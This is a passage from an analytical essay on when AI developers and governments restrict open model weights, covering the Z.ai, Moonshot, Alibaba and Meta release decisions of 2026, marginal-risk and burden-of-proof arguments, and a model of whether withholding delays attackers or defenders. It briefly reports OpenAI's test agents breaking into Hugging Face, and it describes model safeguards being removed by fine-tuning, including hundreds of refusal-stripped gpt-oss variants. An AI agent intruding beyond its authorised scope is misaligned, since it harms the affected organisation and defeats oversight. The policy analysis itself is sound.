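Meta did announce one procedural change. Its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. If Meta publishes those criteria, outsiders could check its decisions against a standard set beforehand, but the essay doesn't include them. On biological and chemical risks, it recommends that laboratories keep making their models safer and that governments control harmful materials and approve new treatments faster. The only condition it gives for changing strategy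 is "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". This is a poor condition for open weights, because by the time the examples appeared, people would already have the model that helped cause them.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the model matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. That level of capability was therefore not enough to make Z.ai withhold the model.

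On Friday 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said that the weights would follow two weeks later. The new model had turned out to be much better than its predecessor at both finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios, Z.ai opened a disclosure site the same day, listing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

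Three days later Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, linked to the launch and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that his warning came weeks after OpenAI's own test agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI also competes with Z.ai for customers, but his warning may still be right.

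Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, as scheduled. It released the full model under its own licence rather than the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2 and a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash. According to a Chinese news report on GLM-5.3, anyone may run the model, fine-tune it and use it commercially, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering it to others as a service.

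Z.ai gave safety as the reason for the delay, which is plausible given its admission that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. But it set the length of the delay before it had finished testing, and it seems to have named no result that would have made the delay longer. A fixed date is easier to keep to than a threshold, but it doesn't depend on what the testers find.

The delay also cost Z.ai little. It sold hosted access to GLM-5.3 throughout, through subscriptions of $18 to $168 a month, and for two weeks no other company could offer the model more cheaply. Z.ai's motives for the licence are similarly mixed. It makes sense to review a big cloud company's safeguards, because many people may reach the model through it. But Z.ai can also make money from cloud companies, and by early October Amazon's Bedrock service was offering GLM-5.3 and paying Z.ai a share based on usage.

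The next release is better evidence that Z.ai meant what it said. On 23 November it gave GLM-5.4 to all subscribers of its coding service, but said it would open the programming interface only after a safety evaluation. It promised to publish the weights "in a responsible manner" but gave no date, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Holding back the interface meant turning away paying customers, but only for nine days. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported that Z.ai opened it on 2 December at the same price as for the previous model. The August delay has begun to look like a habit, but users now know less about when they will get the weights than they did in August.

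### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K2 model on the day it announced the model in July 2025. With Kimi K3, it opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. It left a similar gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn, but this time it announced the release date for the weights at the start.

Moonshot does not seem to have defended its eleven-day delay in releasing Kimi K3's weights on safety grounds. As far as the Concordia AI researcher quoted by eWeek knew, no Chinese developer had publicly defended a delay that way before Z.ai. A commercial motive is plausible, since anyone who wanted the model during those eleven days had to buy it from Moonshot. The delay probably matters less than the model's size. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators, so few users could have moved it to their own machines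 immediately even if the weights had come out on the first day.

Alibaba went further in November 2026, when it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. This disappointed people who expected an open release because Alibaba had published even the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, under commercial restrictions. But Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing many smaller models. Because it sells cloud computing, it has an obvious use for a strong model that customers can't get anywhere else.

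The law may also have played a part. Alibaba was among the companies that met Chinese officials in the summer to discuss limits on foreign access to their models. It might have closed Qwen4-Max to please the officials, because it expected a rule, or to earn more from the model. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, because Alibaba had not said in advance what would make it stop publishing its largest models.

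### The United States supports open weights, then considers a ban

In July 2024, NTIA advised the American government not to restrict published weights yet, but to collect evidence and be ready to act. This is the closest any government has come to a conditional policy on open weights.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave open-source and open-weight models stronger support. It also backed wider access to computing power and the export of complete American systems, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. The administration had already announced that it would rescind a rule on the worldwide export of advanced chips before companies had to comply with it, while promising stricter enforcement against China. DeepSeek had shown that Chinese developers could make excellent models and give them away, and the administration wanted the world to build on American ones. None of these decisions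 was based on a measurement of what open models could do.

In 2026 the worry was hacking. On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to submit new models for 30 days of testing before release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington research institute that favours tight controls on China, reports that the scheme seemed to collapse within weeks, when Anthropic released Fable without going through it. The government responded with the export controls that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In this case there was at least a written procedure before the government acted, but companies could not have predicted the penalty from it because the scheme was voluntary.

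Those controls applied to hosted models. In late July, a year after the Action Plan, officials raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. This conflicts with the plan less than it seems to, because the administration wanted American open models to win and a ban would remove their strongest competitors. It would also deprive American companies of most of the best open weights available to them.

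Zuckerberg argues against such a ban in his August essay. He would rather lift the restrictions on training data that he thinks hold American developers back, and he warns that blocking foreign models would leave people with worse AI and concentrate it in fewer hands. The ban would remove some of Meta's competitors, so his opposition is more persuasive than most corporate statements about openness. But he has another interest, because he also wants American developers to be free to train on the outputs of other companies' models.

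No general ban seems to have followed. In August the administration still appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models, and in September it was reportedly considering liability for companies that host Chinese ones. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its cloud service in October, which it is unlikely to have done if American companies had been forbidden to use the model.

### China praises open source and considers export controls

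Chinese leaders have publicly supported open source for years. In 2025 Beijing issued an international action plan that called for cross-border open-source communities. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

While he was saying this, his officials were discussing how to restrict it. The Commerce Ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others since June about limits on foreign access to advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. FDD's analyst thinks concern about hacking ability is behind the talks, and compares them with the American controls on Anthropic. The ministry also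 wanted heavier criminal penalties for people who copy Chinese models by training on their outputs, which sounds more like protecting an industry.

Such limits would be a new kind of rule for China. Its main generative AI regulation, from 2023, applies to companies that offer services to the Chinese public. These companies must meet content and privacy requirements, and some must pass a security assessment.

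Xi's speech does not settle which side will win. Webster (2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*) points out that "open source and openness" was an official phrase in 2017, before large language models existed, and that Xi's next point was the need for security and control. In his view, Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at any time, so it evidently did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

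China benefits considerably from open models. They have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, they attract investors and talent to young companies, and they undercut expensive American models. They also suit companies that cannot buy enough chips to serve all their users themselves.

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to turn Beijing against open weights than dissidents' use of them. He doubts that dissident use will do so, as many people expect, because anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance whatever software they use, and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. No official appears to have said how serious an attack would have to be.

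Gradient Flow wrote in July that nothing had been decided, and expected the first real signal to come from how the big Chinese laboratories released their next models. The signals since then have been mixed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so Beijing had not imposed a general ban by then. But Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, and Z.ai gave no date for the weights of GLM-5.4. Private government pressure over particular models could explain this pattern, and ordinary business decisions could too.

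### The cases by reason

In the table, "stated" means that the decision-maker gave the reason itself, and "likely" or "possible" means that the circumstances suggest it.

| Case | Safety | Commerce | Rivalry | Law | Announced beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February 2019 | stated | possible (publicity) | | | a general warning |
| OpenAI publishes all of GPT-2, November 2019 | stated | | likely (replications) | | a date for discussion |
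| OpenAI only hosts GPT-3, June 2020 | stated | stated | | | a general warning |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | | likely | likely | | thresholds that could have blocked it |
| Meta keeps Muse Spark closed | stated as a caution | likely | likely | | a general reservation |
| Meta resumes open releases, August 2026 | stated | likely | stated | | nothing specific |
| Moonshot delays Kimi K3 weights, July 2026 | | likely | | | nothing known |
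| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3 weights, August 2026 | stated | possible | | | nothing known |
| Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed, November 2026 | | likely | possible | possible | nothing known |
| US backs open weights, July 2025 | | likely | stated | | nothing specific |
| Anthropic withdraws two hosted models, June 2026 | | | | stated | a voluntary test period |
| US floats a ban on Chinese models, July 2026 | possible | | likely | | nothing known |
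| China discusses export controls, from June 2026 | likely | possible | likely | | nothing known |

The thirteen cases in the table show that positions do change, and in more than one direction. They cannot show how often, because the table includes only changes that somebody announced or a reporter noticed. A company that quietly dropped a plan to publish weights would not appear. The table also leaves out developers that have never published the weights of a leading model and have had no policy to reverse. Anthropic is the exception, included because a government order interrupted its hosted models.

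The entries for safety are also less informative than they look, because a developer that wants to keep a model for itself can nearly always cite a risk. Safety is easiest to believe as the main reason when a company gives up sales for it. Z.ai's nine days without a GLM-5.4 interface are about the only clear example here, and a small one.

Developers fairly soon lifted the restrictions in the table that they had justified mainly by safety, after 264 days for GPT-2 and two weeks for GLM-5.3. OpenAI's move to hosted models, which also brought in money, has lasted more than six years for its best systems. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, or the early dangers may really have been modest. Still, when people are told that a model must stay closed for safety, they have some reason to ask how much the developer earns while it is closed.

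## What would justify restricting a model's weights?

A company that earns money by keeping a model closed may still be right that the model is dangerous. To check its claim, people need some idea of what a good case for restriction would contain. Seven considerations recur in the debate over open weights:

1. how severe the possible harm is
2. how much the release would add to risks that already exist
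3. whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it
4. whether the model's safeguards would survive modification
5. what people would lose if the weights stayed private
6. whether a less costly measure would reduce the risk enough
7. whether a restriction would keep the capability from anyone dangerous

Restricting a model's weights is hard to justify if a less burdensome measure would work, or if dangerous people would get the capability anyway. Otherwise, whoever decides has to weigh the harms of release against its benefits, usually with poor information about both.

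### How bad the harm could be

The worst case most people have in mind is an engineered pandemic. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a model with an expert virologist's skills, whose weights could help people without expertise make a catastrophic weapon. Nobody could undo such a harm, so even a small chance of it counts heavily in favor of restriction.

Severity alone can't justify a restriction. Anyone can describe a catastrophe, and if that were enough, nobody could ever publish a capable model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in favour of open models, usefully points out that risk depends on probability and consequence, and also on how confident people are in their estimates of both.

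A model may also be harmless in most respects and dangerous in one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The provider of a hosted model can try to block a single subject and offer the rest, but a developer that publishes weights releases all of the model's abilities together. One grave enough risk is therefore probably sufficient reason to restrict the weights, unless the developer can first remove the ability that creates it.

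People disagree about which harms could justify restricting weights. Tse and colleagues leave out the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that danger more than hosting the model does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants developers to test for this danger in both open and closed models.

### What the release adds

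Criminals could do much of what people fear from open models before those models existed. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed measuring only a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. They adapted their six-step method from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system and how, and tried it out on two kinds of misuse.

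| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat and who poses it | hackers, small groups, states | individuals and online groups |
| Describe the risk without open models | attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Describe existing defences | layered security; rewards for reporting flaws | platforms take images down |
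| Look for evidence of added risk | no known case of malicious use | many cases; users can train a model on one person's face |
| Ask how easily new defences could help | fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models | hard, since the models run on a phone |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | defenders will keep having better tools | published models will stay in use |
| Result | low marginal risk | considerable marginal risk |

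Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. The gaps help explain why researchers had been talking past each other. One group would show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would reply that the same information is on the internet. Both were right, but they hadn't measured how much the model increased the risk beyond that of the internet alone.

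The low rating for finding flaws dates from February 2024 and is less convincing now. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that, by July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Anyone repeating the exercise now would have to re-examine the assumption that defenders have better tools. This doesn't count against the method, which requires researchers to write down such assumptions so that others can notice when they fail.

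Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the method gives no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, leaves out what people lose when a developer publishes nothing, and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Small increases that add up

The main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in any one year is 1%, and every developer accepts a release that raises that chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. If each release adds the full tenth, the first takes the chance to 1.1%, which looks harmless, but 24 take it to almost 10% without any developer breaking the rule.

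Judging each release only by the risk it adds can let the total grow unnoticed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog that fails to notice water slowly coming to the boil. Its remedy is to decide how much total risk is tolerable before measuring what each release adds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "bad risk management policy" for a developer to justify each open release by comparing it with the last. It also warns against treating a hosted model, which its provider can withdraw, as an equal baseline for an open release.

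OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding from its misuse tests that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this kind of comparison a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, and the next developer could compare its own model with models from all three companies.

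If other people's models have already pushed total risk to a fixed ceiling, a developer that withholds a similar model gives up the benefits without reducing the total. The marginal comparison is therefore still the right one for a developer asking what its own release would change. The total matters more to a government, or to a group of developers acting together, because they can influence many releases. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They would also let the limit depend on how well a society can absorb harm, so the same model might be unacceptable before hospitals and software companies strengthened their defences and acceptable afterwards.

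### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights was central to a public dispute in the summer of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. Many more soon added their names.

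The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers cannot control them after release. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and do not want policymakers to assume that closed systems are safer.

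The letter's best evidence was that Hugging Face recently turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help it investigate the break-in by OpenAI's test agents. GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web. The attack came from a closed developer's models, which supports the letter's warning about trusting them.

But it was one incident. In *The refusal nobody tests for*, Pouladian, who owns Nvidia shares and sympathises with the letter, admits that if a closed model's filter cannot tell a defender from an attacker, an open model cannot either and will help both. Closed providers could also solve part of the problem by relaxing their guardrails for vetted defenders.

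Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever wanted to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model.

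He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well. According to Pouladian, he added in a footnote that people who want to cause a catastrophe have mostly lacked the ability, and that AI could change this. Pouladian doubts that a model would help that much, since laboratory work depends on practical skill that nobody writes down, but he calls this argument the weakest part of his own case.

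The two sides were largely discussing different dangers. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days of learning about a flaw, although many owners will be slow to install it. Nobody can distribute a new vaccine that fast. So the signatories could be right about hacking and Amodei right about biological viruses, and a policy that treats both dangers alike will be wrong for at least one of them.

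Amodei proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He thought testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to it because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

### When a test works as a ban

Critics saw the proposal as an indirect ban. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval while Chinese companies went ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Techdirt (2026) agreed that safety testing is important, but expected a legal requirement to become box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. It also asked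 why Amodei wanted a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on another's outputs, if tests would catch dangerous models however they were built. Amodei's stated reason was national security, since distillation helps Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips.

Amodei told his critics that Anthropic usually backs rules that exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending. These exemptions help small developers, but not an open developer whose models are good. AI Frontiers' commentary describes them as a cliff, because when an open model improves enough to lose its exemption, its developer suddenly faces rules that closed companies find easier to follow. Kahn was unpersuaded by the general complaint about regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and all of them have to follow food-safety rules.

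Much depends on what a model must do to pass testing. Amodei wrote in June that the release of a model that fails should be "blocked or reversed", as quoted in BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*, but a government cannot reverse the release of weights. If a model's safeguards must hold against anyone who modifies it, no highly capable open model could pass at present, and the critics are right. If the standard is how much harm the release would add, many open models would pass. Both policies are called "testing", so people who support it may still disagree widely about which models to restrict.

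The US government, meanwhile, moved away from applying the same tests to open and closed models. In August it reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

### Whether safeguards survive

Tse and colleagues note that once a model's weights are public, its developer's only remaining protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo this. An attacker does not need to write the examples, because the model can generate them. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but researchers have recovered such knowledge by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

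Once one skilled person or team strips out a model's safeguards and publishes the result, people with no technical skill can download it. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. A developer should therefore judge a model by what it can do without its safeguards, unless there is good evidence that they will last.

The most promising protection is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can restore an ability the model never learned. Models trained this way resist later tampering much better, and the studies Tse and colleagues cite found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, since a user can still supply the missing information in a document or let the model search for it. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts.

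The fragility of open models' safeguards is a weaker argument for restriction than it first appears. Closed models' safeguards fail too, and customers have overridden them through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell. Safeguards also matter only if the model is capable of causing harm. If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, it makes little difference that a user can train it to stop refusing such requests.

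### What people lose, and what else might work

Some of the benefits of open weights are hard to replace. Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists cannot repeat an experiment after a company retires the model they used, and that some research needs a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people really talk online. Open weights also let more people decide what a model should and should not say, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this for everyone. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to an AI Frontiers commentary.

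Those figures describe the benefits of open models in general. Withholding one particular model sacrifices less, because people can still use the best open model that remains. A fair comparison measures the benefits and dangers of a release against the same baseline. If a developer says its model adds little danger because equivalents exist, it should admit that the model probably adds fairly little benefit too, apart from more competition. If the developer instead claims a large benefit because nothing else is as good, attackers may not have anything as good either.

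AI Frontiers' commentary answers that keeping the best open models always behind the best closed ones is itself harmful, because people who need the most capable systems will have to rent them from a few companies. It calls this "digital feudalism". The concern has some merit. After the American order that interrupted Fable 5 in June, the British government reportedly began to study how losing access to the best models would hurt the country.

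Even when a danger is real, restricting the weights may not be the best way to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues thought it hopeless to stop the spread of general image models, but feasible to remove versions specialised for making sexual images of real people and to take down the images themselves. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' orders to reduce the risk of biological weapons. AI Frontiers' commentary recommends restricting a model only when no such measure can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

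This is a good rule provided that the cheaper measure exists. Getting all DNA companies to screen their orders before the release is harder than recommending that they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence so far about how well such measures work, and notes that developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their models may cause. A developer that relies on other people's defences should therefore be able to show that they are in place, and preferably help pay for them.

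Developers can also use milder restrictions. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. They say developers may publish the weights of green models and should suspend the release of red ones. For yellow models, Tse and colleagues suggest staged release, access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users only. These steps keep some of the benefits of open release, though approved users can leak the weights they download.

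### Whether a restriction can work

A restriction that dangerous people can easily avoid brings burdens but no benefits. Hedlin notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule against publishing weights would leave them available. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) finds Amodei's worries about hacking credible, but expects sophisticated attackers to get advanced capabilities whatever the rules are. An American licensing scheme could also be challenged in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether constitutional protection of speech covers weights, and advises lawmakers to include safeguards for speech either way.

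A restriction can still be worthwhile if some people get around it. Delaying amateurs by a few months may be enough if defenders use the time, and a model that needs a data centre is much easier to keep from amateurs than one that runs on a phone. The argument that somebody else will publish anyway also deserves some suspicion, because every developer can make it about the others. If they all act on it, they will publish a model that each would have preferred nobody publish.

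### The burden of proof

Even if everyone accepted these criteria, they would settle few arguments, because the evidence is usually incomplete. Most people in the debate accept some testing before release but disagree about what should happen when the results are unclear.

AI Frontiers' commentary puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It would permit powerful open models by default and limit them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk, as people would expect before a government limited speech or electricity. It would accept requirements for outside evaluation and a documented decision, but would not let an uncertain result block the release. Published in August 2025, it argued that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. That claim is now much harder to defend for hacking, because a year later OpenAI judged that its Astra model, then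 unreleased, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own safety rules.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues argue that those who want to publish a model's weights should provide credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety.

Testers sometimes cannot tell whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Several developers could not rule this out for models they released in 2025, so they added safeguards. That was a workable compromise for hosted models, but a developer of open weights cannot count on added safeguards to last. In the same position, it would publish the weights under the first standard and withhold them under the second.

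Each standard becomes impossible to meet if taken too far. Nobody can demonstrate that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, just as nobody could for a computer, and nobody can demonstrate harm from a model that has never been released. The letter's phrase "real and demonstrated harms" leaves unclear whether a controlled test counts as a demonstration. If it does, the signatories are fairly close to Amodei, but if only harm to real victims counts, the first proof may come too late to be useful.

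The burden of proof should probably depend on the potential harm. If a model might make scams somewhat cheaper, it is reasonable to demand evidence before restricting it, because banks and the police can adapt. But nobody could repair the mistake of releasing a model that helped start a pandemic, so where that is a possibility, the developer should have to produce good evidence that the model will not help. The developer is also best placed to provide that evidence, since it has the model and knows how it was trained.

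### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined projects that might do irreversible damage to the environment. They found that if better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value, which they named quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible project too often.

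An invented example shows how this applies to weights. Publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 a year for two years. There is a probability p that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also causes a loss of 100. A year of study would reveal the truth. The developer can publish now, or wait a year and publish only if the model is safe:

- publishing now is worth 20 − 100p on average
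- waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p), because one year of benefits is gone and the developer never publishes a dangerous model

Publishing now has a positive expected value when p is below 0.20, so a developer that considered only this option would publish at 0.15. But waiting is worth more than publishing now when p is above one in nine, or about 0.11. At 0.15, publishing now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.5. The difference of 3.5 is the quasi-option value, which *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) defines as what a decision-maker loses by ignoring the chance to delay and learn.

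If the developer learns nothing during the year, it has no reason to wait. It then faces the same gamble as before with only one year of benefits left, so publishing later is worth 10 less than publishing now, whatever the value of p. Even if a test never flags a safe model as dangerous, in this example it has to catch more than about 56% of dangerous models for there to be any value of p at which waiting for the result is the best choice. A developer that asks the public to wait should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, and how.

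Waiting also becomes more attractive if people can use the model in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, shows that uncertainty increases the value of postponing an irreversible step, but can also increase the value of a small trial with limited losses. Hosted access can serve as such a trial. If it provides 6 of the 10 in the first year, and the provider can stop any misuse, waiting beats immediate publication once p is above about 0.04. This is a strong argument for staged release, as long as the provider can stop the misuse and the weights are released when the results are good.

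The calculations also assume that nobody else releases an equally dangerous model while the developer waits. If a rival does so after three months, the developer has prevented only three months of harm and has given up much of the benefit of release.

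## Whom does withholding weights delay, and when should it end?

Withholding a model's weights delays only the people who cannot get an equivalent some other way. An intelligence agency might steal the weights or use a rival's model, while a hospital's security staff would probably go without. A restriction meant to hold back attackers can therefore hold back defenders for longer. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a mathematical model to work out when this happens and what follows from it.

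### Attackers, defenders and their substitutes

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Capable attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can seek a substitute by stealing weights, buying hosted access through an intermediary, training their own model on another model's answers, or downloading a foreign release. Casual attackers, who are more numerous when access is easy, have few such routes. Defenders are the many companies, public bodies and volunteer programmers who protect software, often software that nobody else knows well.

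Suppose the developer keeps the weights private, and capable attackers and defenders find substitutes at random times, each at a constant average rate. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance of finding a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t), so after one year it is 61% for a capable attacker and 50% for a defender.

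If the developer had published the weights, both would have had the model from the first day. Publishing therefore raises the attacker's chance of having the capability a year later by 39 percentage points, and the defender's by 50. Commey also adds up the time each group spends with the capability, giving later years less weight. If a is the attackers' rate, d the defenders' rate and r the yearly discount rate, a restriction gives capable attackers this much extra time:

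(1/r) × [a/(a + r) − d/(d + r)]

The result is positive whenever a is larger than d. With the baseline rates and Commey's discount rate of 0.35, it is about 0.18 years, or just over two months.

This does not show that the developer should publish. Casual attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so publishing raises their chance of having it by nearly 100 percentage points, more than for anyone else. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publishing still helps attackers slightly more because they get five times as much out of the capability. If defenders find substitutes faster, withholding mostly delays attackers, as its supporters hope. When defenders need eight months on average to find a substitute and attackers need five years, publishing helps attackers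 3.7 times as much as defenders.

### Four release policies

Commey scores each of four policies by subtracting the harm it allows and any lasting losses from its benefits. Only the differences between scores matter. He then repeats the calculation for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse and the benefits of openness, and counts how often each policy scores highest.

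| Policy | Baseline score | Best, reference ranges | Best, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access: hosted or vetted use only | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window: selected defenders, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

All these numbers are illustrative because Commey chose the inputs instead of estimating them from data. The percentages are therefore not probabilities that a policy is right, but they do show how much the ranking depends on the assumptions. Controlled access is the best policy almost twice as often when the inputs are allowed to vary more widely. Within the reference ranges, it is best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% when it is in the highest quarter. Two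 people who accept the whole model could still disagree about release because they expect different numbers of casual attackers.

Commey assumes capable attackers can remove safeguards, but in his baseline the safeguards still prevent 62% of casual misuse, while making defenders' work 13% less effective. The 62% may be too high, because casual attackers can easily download copies of the model without the safeguards.

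Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently. In practice, the substitute is often a rival's published model, which both can download on the same day. They then differ in whether they can run it and are allowed to use it. A ban on Chinese models would therefore mostly delay defenders.

### The odds of a head start

A developer can try to favour defenders by giving some of them the model early. This helps only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey gives the chance of that as

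m/(m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a) × t))

where m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, a is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that one of them finishes before it does.

With a deployment rate of 0.5 a year, a defender needs two years on average to deploy protection. With a substitution rate of 4 a year, an attacker needs three months on average to find a substitute. In a one-year window, the defender's chance of deploying protection first is (0.5/4.5) × (1 − e^−4.5) = 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11%. Extending the window forever would raise this only from 11.0% to 11.1%.

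A longer window would barely help a defender this slow. To have an 80% chance against the same attacker, the defender would have to deploy protection in about 23 days on average. At Commey's baseline rates, the defender takes about five months and the attacker about a year. A one-year window then works 70% of the time, while a two-week window, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, would work about 9% of the time.

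In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It limited access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Just Security counted 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They think GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August, gave attackers a comparable model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their dates imply a fairly modest head start of between four and five months.

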